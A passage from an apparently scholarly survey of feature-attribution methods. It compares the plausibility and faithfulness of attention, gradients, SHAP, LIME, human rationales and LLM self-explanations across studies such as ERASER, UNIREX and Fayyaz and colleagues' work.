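The advice is sound on agreement, but checking an explanation against intuition is a test of plausibility. The studies that measure both plausibility and faithfulness show that choosing a method by plausibility alone gives mixed results. On ERASER's film reviews and MultiRC, a developer would choose attention, which has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the choice would be LIME, which is also the most faithful. In HateXplain, the choice would be good for two of the four models and bad for one, and for plain BERT, whether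 it is good depends on the faithfulness score used. A developer can't tell these cases apart without measuring faithfulness, so the procedure has to include the diagnostic scores that Neely and colleagues mention as a possible addition.

Human intuition is least useful for judging attributions when the model has made a mistake. If a model labels "You are a smart woman" misogynous, no word in the sentence is a good reason for that label, so intuition gives people no basis for preferring SHAP to integrated gradients. They can compare the two methods by erasing "woman" and measuring how far the predicted probability of misogyny falls.

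## Controlled experiments with known evidence or trained explanations

In ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which words a model relied on, so most of the studies so far estimated this by erasing words. Some researchers instead build the data themselves, so that they know the evidence and can check whether a method finds it. Others train models to produce explanations that look more like human ones, then measure whether the models' behaviour changes too.

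### Agreement in number and gender

Ding and Koehn took their known evidence from grammar. One of their sentences begins "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". If a language model continues it with "are", the plural should come from "companies", because "U.S." and "Europe" are singular. They call nouns that match the correct verb in number "cues" and the other nouns "attractors". When the model predicts the correct verb, an explanation passes if its highest-scoring cue scores above its highest-scoring attractor. When the model wrongly predicts "is", the highest-scoring attractor must score above the highest-scoring cue. The test therefore judges explanations of the model's actual prediction, whereas human rationales usually justify the correct label.

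Other sentences test gender. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", the cue for a feminine pronoun is "bride" and the attractor is "son".

A model's choice of the next word depends on meaning as well as grammar. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's last layer with a probe, a small classifier that predicts only number (singular or plural) or gender (masculine or feminine). They then used the attribution methods to explain the probe's output.

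Their faithfulness tests compare explanations without erasing anything, following Jacovi and Goldberg's working definition that a faithful explanation should stay the same under changes that don't affect how the model decides. To test *input consistency*, they swapped nouns, so that "The nun bought the son a gift because" became "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and correlated the two sets of word scores. To test *model consistency*, they trained a smaller network to imitate the original and correlated the two networks' explanations of the same text.

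Consistency is limited evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always ranked the second word first would be perfectly consistent but reveal nothing about the model. A low correlation may also reflect a real difference in how the model processes "nun" and "woman".

Ding and Koehn compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) and a Transformer. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. All three methods multiply the gradient by the word's embedding and add up the entries, so their plain gradient is a version of input×gradient. The table gives the share of plausibility tests passed, then the input consistency for cases where the model predicted the correct verb or a feminine pronoun. Higher is better for both.

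| Architecture and test | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gender | 0.403 / 0.447 | 0.984 / 0.560 | 0.881 / 0.735 |
| QRNN, gender | 0.242 / 0.566 | 0.790 / 0.184 | 0.768 / 0.499 |
| Transformer, gender | 0.781 / 0.545 | 0.994 / 0.775 | 0.806 / 0.542 |
| LSTM, number | 0.304 / 0.532 | 0.950 / 0.481 | 0.888 / 0.736 |
| QRNN, number | 0.511 / 0.226 | 0.707 / 0.166 | 0.797 / 0.448 |
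| Transformer, number | 0.723 / 0.367 | 0.895 / 0.604 | 0.849 / 0.521 |

For the QRNN on gender (the Winobias dataset), the two scores rank the three methods in opposite orders. SmoothGrad is the most plausible and the least consistent. The plain gradient is the most consistent, but it passes only 24 per cent of the plausibility tests, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the QRNN predicted a masculine pronoun, integrated gradients was slightly more consistent than the plain gradient (0.622 against 0.566), but SmoothGrad was still last, at 0.239.

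On the Transformer, by contrast, SmoothGrad leads on both scores in both tests. It also leads on two other datasets, one of newspaper sentences and one of longer documents, where Ding and Koehn measured only plausibility and model consistency.

Across the four datasets and three architectures, the most plausible method was also the most consistent between the original and the smaller model in 9 of 12 cases, again counting the correct or feminine predictions. Picking at random would find the most consistent method in about 4. Plausibility was therefore a useful guide here, but all three failures were on the LSTM or the QRNN, and a developer could not have foreseen them from the plausibility scores.

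Small changes to the model or the method can also change the result. When Ding and Koehn replaced the four-layer QRNN with its three-layer imitation, integrated gradients improved from 0.768 to 0.974 on plausibility for gender, and from 0.499 to 0.891 on input consistency. Using the L2 norm instead of the sum lowered SmoothGrad's plausibility on the LSTM from 0.984 to 0.625. The L2 norm often helps in other tests, but it discards the sign, which matters here because attractors should count against the prediction.

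### Planted shortcuts

People would accept grammatical cues as evidence but not shortcuts, so shortcuts are a harder test for any method that people choose by its plausibility. As described earlier, Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words that predicted the label. A method that correctly ranks such a word first becomes less plausible as a result. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the planted words.

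Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, because the original evidence is still there. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by weakening the original evidence first. In a task with two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. Without the planted cue, a model's expected accuracy can then be no higher than

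$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, and a model with 97 per cent accuracy must be using the cue.

One experiment used 12,000 beer reviews with randomly assigned labels. Every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer learned to classify the reviews with over 97 per cent accuracy. The articles were its only useful evidence, but they received 8.6 per cent of the attention while making up 7.9 per cent of the words. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3 per cent over 11 training runs.

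Zhou and colleagues then made the articles informative in only one half of each review. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones in the first half received 12.6 per cent, so a reader of these heat maps couldn't have found the shortcut.

The LSTM mixes neighbouring words before the attention layer, so weight on the word after "the" may partly reflect the article, but that doesn't make the heat map any more useful. Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better. In the first experiment, almost all selected articles nearly perfectly. In the second, one of the two types often selected useless articles as well.

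Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to images. They trained 100 classifiers to tell apart pairs of similar bird species with random labels, and altered the images in one class with a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the classifiers exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. A correct explanation of these classifiers should place nearly all of its attribution inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, with 69 per cent, but the region covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40 per cent. The methods also identified a watermark's role more easily when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction.

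They repeated the test with labels that were only partly random, which lets a model combine the planted cue with the birds' real features. No single attribution is then correct, but the Shapley value gives a lower limit on the share of credit the altered region should receive. For a nearly perfect classifier, this limit is $1.5 - r$, where $r$ is the fraction of labels that are original, so it is 80 per cent if 70 per cent of the labels are original. Many of the saliency maps fell below the limit.

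These tests measure faithfulness directly, but they use simple, artificial evidence. If a method fails to find "the" when a model has no other evidence to use, it is hard to trust on ordinary reviews. Success is less informative, since a real model may combine dozens of weak cues. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers run the tests before applying a method to the actual model.

### Training an image classifier's explanations

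If plausible explanations were a sign of sound reasoning, training a model to give more plausible explanations might improve the reasoning too. This is the hope behind explanation-guided training, which adds a penalty based on human rationales to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guidance}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance.

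In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with planted shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained classifiers to name the item. In the training images, one of three shortcuts also predicted the class: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of these images. In the main test set, the shortcuts were random, so a model that relied on them would do badly. The outline of the clothing item served as the human rationale.

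They compared four forms of guidance, which they took from the VisFIS study by Ying and colleagues:

| Name in the paper | What the penalty discourages | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Errors on images that show only the item | Training images |
| Uncertainty | Confident predictions when the item is covered | Training images |
| Invariance | Attribution outside the item | Explanation |
| Alignment | Any mismatch between the attribution map and the item's outline | Explanation |

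"Sufficiency" here is a way of training a model, not the faithfulness score of the same name, so "foreground-only training" is a clearer term.

The two penalties on the explanation raised the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Foreground-only training raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. For each form of guidance, Dembinsky and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts, so even the gain of 1.6 points may be somewhat too high.

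They also tested directly what the models used, by showing them only the item or only the shortcut. Training on the foreground alone shifted the models most reliably towards the item. It worked best against the coloured square and strongly predictive backgrounds, because keeping only the item removes both. It did little to reduce reliance on the tint, which also covers the item. Penalties on the explanation had smaller and less consistent effects.

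The gains in plausibility also depended on the attribution method. Dembinsky and colleagues applied the penalties to plain gradients during training. Afterwards, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all placed more attribution on the item, but occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which measure changes in the output, showed smaller and less consistent gains. If the models had started relying on the item, these three methods should have shown this too. The uneven gains suggest that training changed the gradients more than it changed the models' decisions.

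### What happened to faithfulness

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with the Decaying Degradation Score. One replaces the pixels of an image in small steps, once from the most to the least important and once in the reverse order, and records after each step whether the classifier still makes its original prediction. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the original prediction survives the first $i$ steps when the most important pixels go first, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the same for the reverse order. Over $n$ steps, the score is

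$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(b_i - a_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3 .$$

Higher scores are better. With a faithful explanation, the prediction changes early when the important pixels come first and late when they come last. The cubic weighting gives early steps more weight, so with 20 steps, the first quarter of the pixels accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

No form of guidance improved this score consistently. On ResNet18, a convolutional network, the penalties on the explanation helped some gradient-based methods in some settings. On a vision Transformer, where the scores started lower, improvements were more common but followed no stable order. Shortcut type and strength didn't predict whether the score rose or fell either.

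Foreground-only training often lowered faithfulness scores on ResNet18. When backgrounds matched the class 95 per cent of the time, this training made the classifier more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues also combined all four forms of guidance against a strongly predictive coloured square, which raised accuracy, reliance on the item and plausibility but lowered faithfulness.

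For the combined guidance, they suggest that the explanations shifted towards the item more than the model did. The original explanations could be very faithful because they correctly highlighted the coloured square. After training, the explanations highlighted the item, but the model was still somewhat sensitive to the square.

That account doesn't fit foreground-only training as well, because that training doesn't constrain the explanations. The scores may also have fallen because the classifiers became more robust. The score counts only changes of label, so a classifier that still recognises a shirt with many pixels missing can score lower even if the explanation ranks the pixels correctly. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility means that the lower scores don't prove the explanations are worse. The comparison is also between different models, but it is still evidence against inferring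 faithfulness from plausibility.

Explanation-guided training may work better when the target is causally connected to the correct answer, which a hand-drawn outline of an object may not be. Dembinsky and colleagues point to work by Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) on finding crack tips in materials, where the target had this connection because it came from the physical stress field around the crack.

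### Attention trained on experts' marks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, tried to raise plausibility in text classifiers. They used 2,762 sentences from American news outlets. Experts had labelled half of the sentences as biased and, in those, had highlighted the words responsible, on average fewer than 2 of about 31 tokens.

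Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes, once normally and once with a penalty for differences between the last layer's attention and the experts' marks. They then explained the models with the last layer's attention, with attention rollout, and with attention multiplied by its gradient. The first three columns give AUROC (0.5 is chance) without and with the penalty. The last column gives circuit retention, a measure of the model's internal structure.

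| Model | Attention | Rollout | Attention×gradient | Circuit retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 0.523 → 0.476 | 0.497 → 0.506 | 0.583 → 0.566 | 0.565 → 0.566 |
| BERT, large | 0.554 → 0.487 | 0.515 → 0.496 | 0.621 → 0.535 | 0.921 → 0.414 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.492 → 0.575 | 0.426 → 0.465 | 0.687 → 0.674 | 0.287 → 0.487 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.470 → 0.512 | 0.484 → 0.522 | 0.620 → 0.661 | 0.071 → 0.032 |

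The training raised plausibility in only 6 of 12 cases. The test set has roughly 200 biased sentences, and they differ widely, so changes below about 0.06 could be noise. Only three changes are larger, and two of them are decreases. On both BERT models, plausibility fell even for the attention weights that the penalty acted on directly. The same happened with Mathew and colleagues' supervised BERT on hate speech.

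The penalty may be partly responsible. It rescales the attention in each sentence to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared error over all tokens. Because experts marked so few tokens, a model can get a low error by concentrating its attention on one unmarked token. In a typical biased sentence, that would give an error of about 0.09, compared with 0.25 if every token were at 0.5. The penalty can therefore fall considerably without any attention moving to the marked words.

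To measure circuit retention, Chen and colleagues masked the words experts had marked and ran the model on the masked sentences. They then restored the original activations of the 30 most influential attention heads and measured how much this recovered the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences. A value of 1 means these heads recovered the whole gap in predicted probability between the two groups.

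Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between plausibility and retention. Across the eight models, their published figures give a rank correlation of −0.31 between best AUROC and retention, which is far from significant. The highest retention, 0.921, is also unreliable because the original gap for the heads to recover in that model was only 0.016.

Even a strong correlation would have been weak evidence about attribution methods. Retention measures whether a small set of the model's components can carry the signal from the marked words, so it would be the same whether the model was explained with attention, gradients or random numbers. The study therefore compares the plausibility of explanations with a property of the models, not with the faithfulness of the same explanations.

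### Training for both scores at once

The clearest case of high scores on both sides comes from Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*. They trained a text classifier together with an extractor, a second network that reads the same text and gives every word an importance score. The training loss contains both kinds of score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}} .$$

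UNIREX's plausibility term trains the extractor to predict which words people marked. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency terms train the classifier to predict the correct answer from the extractor's top words alone, and not to predict it when those words are removed. When the two networks are separate, the extractor learns only from human rationales, and UNIREX makes the explanation faithful by changing the classifier to fit it.

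The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in that order. The first two columns are results from using integrated gradients to explain the classifier, and the other two are results from using a separate extractor. SST consists of sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Normal training | Trained for faithfulness | Trained for plausibility | Trained for both |
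|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.499 / 0.119 / 0.258 | 0.481 / 0.292 / 0.171 | 0.844 / 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.858 / 0.319 / 0.167 |
| Film reviews | 0.089 / 0.134 / 0.219 | 0.091 / 0.505 / 0.122 | 0.943 / 0.024 / 0.238 | 0.937 / 0.283 / 0.216 |
| CoS-E | 0.401 / 0.216 / 0.378 | 0.470 / 0.297 / 0.286 | 0.761 / 0.180 / 0.390 | 0.764 / 0.293 / 0.321 |
| MultiRC | 0.187 / 0.162 / 0.222 | 0.188 / 0.505 / −0.071 | 0.718 / 0.127 / 0.322 | 0.719 / 0.135 / 0.165 |
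| e-SNLI | 0.478 / 0.308 / 0.414 | 0.453 / 0.330 / 0.383 | 0.879 / 0.311 / 0.371 | 0.870 / 0.335 / 0.346 |

Training for plausibility alone produced highlights that closely resembled human ones, but their comprehensiveness was lower than that of integrated gradients on three datasets. On film reviews, the highlights had a near-perfect plausibility score of 0.943, yet removing them barely changed the classifier's output. Adding the faithfulness terms improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five datasets and changed plausibility by less than 0.015. The classifiers lost between 0.3 and 2.4 points of accuracy or F1.

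So plausibility and faithfulness scores don't have to conflict. But on film reviews and MultiRC, training classifiers to produce human-looking highlights as well as faithful ones made both faithfulness scores much worse than training for faithfulness alone. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness was 0.135 with both goals and 0.505 with faithfulness alone.

The normal classifiers are also a weak baseline, because Chan and colleagues ran integrated gradients with only 3 steps to save time. With 50 steps and the same classifier, its comprehensiveness on SST rises from 0.119 to 0.265. That is much closer to the 0.319 from joint training, which varied by 0.090 between runs.

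In another of their experiments, they trained SST classifiers to be faithful to highlights fixed in advance. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 when the highlights were the words people had marked, 0.242 when they were the words people had *not* marked, and 0.171 when they were random. Accuracy stayed at about 93 to 94 per cent throughout. Sufficiency differed more, at 0.249 for the marked words and 0.357 for the unmarked ones. Training can evidently make a classifier depend on almost any words, at least as measured by comprehensiveness.

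UNIREX therefore has a different purpose from the comparisons of attribution methods. It can help a developer who can retrain the classifier and wants it to rely on human-like evidence, but it doesn't explain an existing classifier, because the faithfulness terms change the classifier.

Chan and colleagues rank methods by the average of their faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This average can hide a gap between a method's plausibility and its faithfulness. Extractors trained only for plausibility beat all the earlier methods in their group on this score, although their faithfulness was the worst in the group.

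The UNIREX user study also shows a weakness in plausibility scores. Five people saw 50 SST sentences with highlights and guessed what each model had predicted. One competing system, A2R trained on human rationales, matched those rationales about as well as UNIREX did (0.856 against 0.858). But people guessed its predictions correctly only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for UNIREX. A2R often highlighted good evidence for the correct label and then predicted the other one, which a score based on overlap with human rationales doesn't penalise.

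### Training on evidence from the model

Later work also uses human rationales in training. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) applies the sufficiency score to the rationales themselves to examine whether they contain enough information for a model to learn from.

Some researchers study self-explanations, in which a large language model states the reasons for its own answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples from the model's behaviour instead of human annotations. It identifies a word that influenced the model's prediction and trains the model to name that word, or to repeat the text with the word blacked out. On 1,000 examples from a tweet dataset, these constructed explanations were more faithful than the models' original ones.

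*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this kind of training can't reuse a fixed set of correct explanations, because faithfulness depends on how a particular model's decisions change when its input does. Human rationales can be reused because they don't depend on the model.

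## Words chosen by people and by language models

Researchers can treat a human rationale as an explanation of the model, erase the words that people marked, and measure how the output changes. The rationale's plausibility score is perfect by definition, because plausibility scores measure agreement with human rationales. If plausible explanations were always faithful, human rationales would do at least as well on erasure tests as any attribution method.

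### Human rationales under erasure

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran this test on six datasets. Four came from ERASER (film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI). The other two were SST and WikiAttack, a collection of comments by Wikipedia editors in which annotators marked every personal attack. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), an LSTM and RoBERTa. Higher sufficiency is better under their definition, so we subtract their figures from 1 to get the drop in probability used so far.

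Human rationales often scored poorly on faithfulness. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, removing the words people had marked lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC, although they were supposed to contain the evidence.

The results also depended heavily on the model. On five of the six datasets, human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with the logistic regression or the random forest. Their comprehensiveness was much better with RoBERTa and close to zero with the two simpler models. Low confidence in the simpler models could explain both differences. A classifier that is never very confident can't lose much confidence, whichever words one removes, so its sufficiency looks good and its comprehensiveness looks bad. Carton and colleagues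 propose rescaling both scores to correct for this.

Comprehensiveness also varied between classes, even where the rationales were about equally long. In FEVER, removing the evidence that refutes a claim affected RoBERTa more than removing the evidence that supports one. The rescaling removed that difference, which suggests that it came from the model's tendency to predict "supports". Differences remained in film reviews and MultiRC, where human rationales were more comprehensive for negative reviews and false answers.

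In WikiAttack, annotators marked attacks, so a harmless comment usually has an empty rationale. The classifier predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale can get a nearly perfect sufficiency score. For the comment "makes sense. have a good one", the classifier's probability fell by only 0.03 when it was given the empty rationale instead of the full text.

A low score can come from incomplete annotation as well as from a model that uses strange evidence. One WikiAttack comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. Removing the marked one changed the probability by 0.001 because the other insult was still there. In a FEVER example about a music album, the annotator didn't mark the album's title, and the probability fell sharply when the model saw only the marked words. The model was at fault in an e-SNLI pair where a man "sits on a couch" in one sentence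 and "is laying down" in the other. A person needs only those words to see the contradiction, but keeping only the marked words lowered the model's probability by 0.998.

Carton and colleagues then measured accuracy instead of confidence. They gave RoBERTa only the marked words, either just at test time or in both training and testing. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the model that read full texts. On MultiRC, the model trained on full texts became less confident but more accurate when it saw only the marked words. On SST, its confidence fell by almost the same amount, but its accuracy also fell.

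Training on the marked words helped most on e-SNLI. So the words people marked contain much of the information needed for the label, but the classifier trained on full texts didn't make good use of them when they appeared alone. It may have relied on other words as well, or handled unfamiliar fragments badly. Retraining would fix either problem, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

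A last test removes a growing random share of the marked words from each rationale. If a rationale contains several words that are each enough for the prediction, like "dull" and "boring", the remaining ones should keep the prediction stable for a while, and the removed ones, added to the rest of the text, should quickly restore the prediction there. Carton and colleagues found this pattern in film reviews, SST and WikiAttack. In e-SNLI, by contrast, losing a few marked words quickly made the rationale insufficient, but those few words did little on their own. This makes sense for a task about the relation between two sentences, where "sits" is informative only when compared with "laying".

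The study shows that perfect plausibility doesn't guarantee high faithfulness scores. It includes no attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether they would have scored higher. A comprehensiveness of 0.4 could be low for a selection of that length, or it could be the highest that any such selection can achieve.

### Asking the model to name the words

Fayyaz and colleagues make that comparison for large language models and add a third source of highlights. A language model that follows instructions can name the words that mattered, a kind of self-explanation that requires no access to the model's internals. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these were the only explanations the researchers could test. For three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the researchers could also compute attention, saliency and input×gradient.

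The experiments used 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and about a hundred short biographies from MedicalBios, where the task is to identify which of five medical occupations a person has. The language models received either a detailed or a short prompt requesting the key words. In the fairest version of the test, every method had to select as many words as people had marked in the same text.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages, and higher is better in every column. The first two columns give token F1 before fine-tuning. The last two give the flip rate after Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each task, using labels but no rationales.

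| Source of the words | F1, e-SNLI | F1, MedicalBios | Flip rate, e-SNLI | Flip rate, MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 100 | 100 | 62.00 | 24.11 |
| Input×gradient | 44.76 | 39.48 | 56.00 | 15.18 |
| Saliency | 39.78 | 36.36 | 55.00 | 14.29 |
| Short prompt | 44.65 | 58.17 | 50.67 | 16.07 |
| Detailed prompt | 41.67 | 58.85 | 47.00 | 16.07 |
| Attention | 30.56 | 24.30 | 48.67 | 5.36 |
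| Random words | 27 | 22 | 36.67 | 6.25 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the words a model names when prompted match people's choices better than attributions do, while attributions are more faithful. Llama-3's results support each half of this conclusion on a different dataset. On MedicalBios, the prompted words match people's choices far better than input×gradient's do, but they also flip more predictions, by a single biography. On e-SNLI, input×gradient flips 5 to 9 points more predictions than the prompts, but its F1 is practically the same as the short prompt's. The F1 scores also describe the model before fine-tuning and the flip rates describe it afterwards, so neither dataset clearly shows both results for the same model.

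With 300 sentence pairs, each e-SNLI flip rate has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the ranking of neighbouring methods in the table is uncertain. The general pattern is more certain because it recurs on other models. On Mistral, all three attribution methods flip more e-SNLI predictions (45 to 53 per cent) than either prompt (37 and 40). On Llama-2, the short prompt flips 55.00 per cent, slightly more than saliency or input×gradient but less than attention (61.00).

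For Llama-2 on e-SNLI, where both scores are available for the same fine-tuned model, whether they agree depends on how the prompt is worded. They disagree mildly for the detailed prompt, which scores higher than input×gradient on plausibility (an F1 of 50.58 against 46.01) but lower on faithfulness (a flip rate of 50.33 against 53.33). The short prompt scores higher than input×gradient on both, with an F1 of 49.43 and a flip rate of 55.00.

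Fine-tuning also raised the F1 of input×gradient on Llama-2 by more than 9 points and that of saliency by more than 8, while the scores of the two prompts changed by about 2 points or less. The training did not use rationales. Most likely, the model learned to use the words that people use, and the gradients reflected this change. The words it named when prompted had matched people's choices from the beginning, whether or not the model used them.

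### Where human rationales beat the attributions

On both datasets, masking the words that people marked flips more of Llama-3's predictions than masking the words from any other source (first row of the table).

When the number of words is equal, human rationales flip more predictions than words selected by prompting in all 12 comparisons on the three fine-tuned models. Fayyaz and colleagues write that attributions did worse than human rationales in half of the cases, but we count 16 of 18 in the equal-length results. The exceptions are saliency on Mistral and attention on Llama-2, both on e-SNLI.

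The annotators' words, which have perfect plausibility, are usually the most faithful as well. This is weaker support for choosing explanations by plausibility than it seems, because the annotators had no access to the models. Their words, like those GPT-4 chose in Lu and Ma's study, probably do well because the classifiers use much the same evidence as a reader would.

The result is compatible with those of Carton and colleagues, because human rationales can score far below perfect and still score higher than the available alternatives. On MedicalBios, masking the words people marked flips at most a quarter of the predictions, whereas masking the whole biography flips about three quarters or more. Much of the information these models use must therefore be in the unmarked words, either only there or in the marked words as well.

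Prompting does worse partly because the models don't always follow the instructions. They sometimes list words that don't occur in the text, which leaves fewer words to mask. When Fayyaz and colleagues prompted Llama-2 for one word per biography, they could mask only 0.2 words on average. At other times, the models list too many words. Masking all the words that Mistral lists flips about 30 per cent of MedicalBios predictions, more than any attribution method does, but mostly because more of the text is masked.

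### The same untuned models on both scores

On MedicalBios, the models could do the task reasonably well without fine-tuning, so both scores can be compared on the same untuned models. Each method could select up to 13 per cent of the words. Each cell gives F1, then the flip rate.

| Source of the words | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 28.97 / 50.00 | 31.35 / 31.82 | 27.80 / 36.11 |
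| Input×gradient | 27.51 / 44.32 | 30.96 / 29.09 | 29.83 / 40.74 |
| Detailed prompt | 41.17 / 28.41 | 43.98 / 33.64 | 47.58 / 45.37 |
| Short prompt | 42.05 / 30.68 | 45.65 / 26.36 | 46.91 / 46.30 |

The two prompts produce more plausible highlights than the two gradient methods on all three models. On Mistral, the prompts are much less faithful, by up to 22 points, which is too large a gap to be noise. On Llama-3, they are slightly more faithful than both gradient methods. On Llama-2, one prompt is the most faithful of the four methods and the other is the least. A developer who tested a prompt on Llama-3 and then used it on Mistral would still get plausible highlights, but they would be much less faithful.

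### Plausible words from models that ignored the text

On e-SNLI, the untuned open models were around 33 per cent accurate, the same as guessing among three labels. Some gave every pair of sentences the same label. Masking every word in both sentences changed only 2.33 per cent of Mistral's answers and 0.34 per cent (one pair in 300) of Llama-2's.

No selection of words can score well on faithfulness in this situation, and none did. The human rationales flipped 4.00 and 2.02 per cent of predictions. But the key words Llama-2 listed when asked matched human rationales with an F1 of up to 50.93, almost twice the random baseline and better than Llama-3's. Llama-2 could name the words that relate a sentence pair to a label without using them to choose the label.

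The F1 scores apply to explanations of the correct label rather than of Llama-2's own answer, which weakens the contrast a little. A user who knows the correct answer and sees fitting words next to it would still be misled about what the model did.

The models were responding to the instruction. In an example from Llama-2, input×gradient puts most of the importance on the word "entailment" in the list of possible answers and very little on the two sentences. When Fayyaz and colleagues also let saliency select words from the instruction, masking the selected words changed 97 per cent of Mistral's answers and all of Llama-2's. This is unsurprising, since without the instruction the model has no description of the task, but it shows that a low flip rate for the sentences doesn't mean that masking can't change the model's answers.

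For this reason, Fayyaz and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness on fine-tuned models. That makes the test more informative, but it also selects for models that use the input in sensible ways, and plausible words are most likely to be faithful in those models. Developers often use language models without fine-tuning, and for these models, masking the entire input first is a quick way to check whether any highlight could be faithful.

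### Why self-explanations might be faithful

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, suggest why named words sometimes do well. They asked Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B to classify 200 food recall titles by hazard and 200 film review snippets by sentiment. In a typical recall title, experts had marked one or two words, such as the name of a bacterium. The models then had to name as many phrases as people had marked.

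The researchers compared the phrases named by the language models and the human markings with three attribution methods: input×gradient, attention multiplied by its gradient, and their own "inverted gradient", which estimates how the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output. They masked the texts in steps of 20 per cent, starting with either the most or the least important tokens.

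On food recalls, the most faithful explanations were generally the named phrases, the human markings and the inverted gradient. The named phrases correlated with the human markings, but the inverted gradient did not on any of the three models. Randl and colleagues found no clear connection between how closely a method matched the human markings and how faithful it was.

On film reviews, the human markings again did well with the two larger models. None of the three gradient-based methods correlated with the human markings. The named phrases matched the markings exactly in some cases and missed them completely in others.

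Human markings are faithful too, so Randl and colleagues argue that the named phrases are probably faithful because they imitate human judgement. A model could do this without any insight into its own workings, as long as it can predict what people consider important and classifies texts on a similar basis. The untuned Llama-2 fits this account well, because it named plausible words but those words had no influence on its answers. A planted shortcut would test the account better, since a model that names words by imitating people should leave out the shortcut even when it determines the answer.

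The experiment is less conclusive than the argument. The models classified food hazards poorly (macro-averaged F1 of 0.30 to 0.36). Human markings and named phrases only separate selected tokens from unselected ones, so the order of masking is random within each group. In a short recall title, the first step of 20 per cent probably covers all the marked words and some unmarked ones, so most of the remaining curve reflects random masking.

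Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *Mind the Gap*, a follow-up with three tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They find that self-explanations largely agree with human judgement but do not fully follow the model's decision process. They describe the words a model picks out as its "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

### Newer models and other tasks

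Brandl and Eberle (2024) report more favourable results for self-explanations in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*. The latest version of their study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral on three tasks: sentiment, signs of forced labour in texts, and climate claims. The words the models named were at least as faithful as human rationales. The advantage was clearest over the first 10 per cent of masked tokens, where a short list of words should matter most.

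This conflicts with the 12 comparisons in which Fayyaz and colleagues found that the words models named were less faithful than the words people chose. The newer models may be better at identifying what they rely on, or just better at returning the requested words. The tasks also differ, and Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their models for the comparison. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

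The attributions in Brandl and Eberle's study often fell on formatting tokens, which makes them implausible but not necessarily wrong. Edin and colleagues suspected that their clinical model stored information about nearby words at punctuation marks. Randl and colleagues similarly suggest that punctuation may help a model process language without being evidence for a particular label. If so, a test that masks only the text would undervalue an explanation that correctly describes the model's processing.

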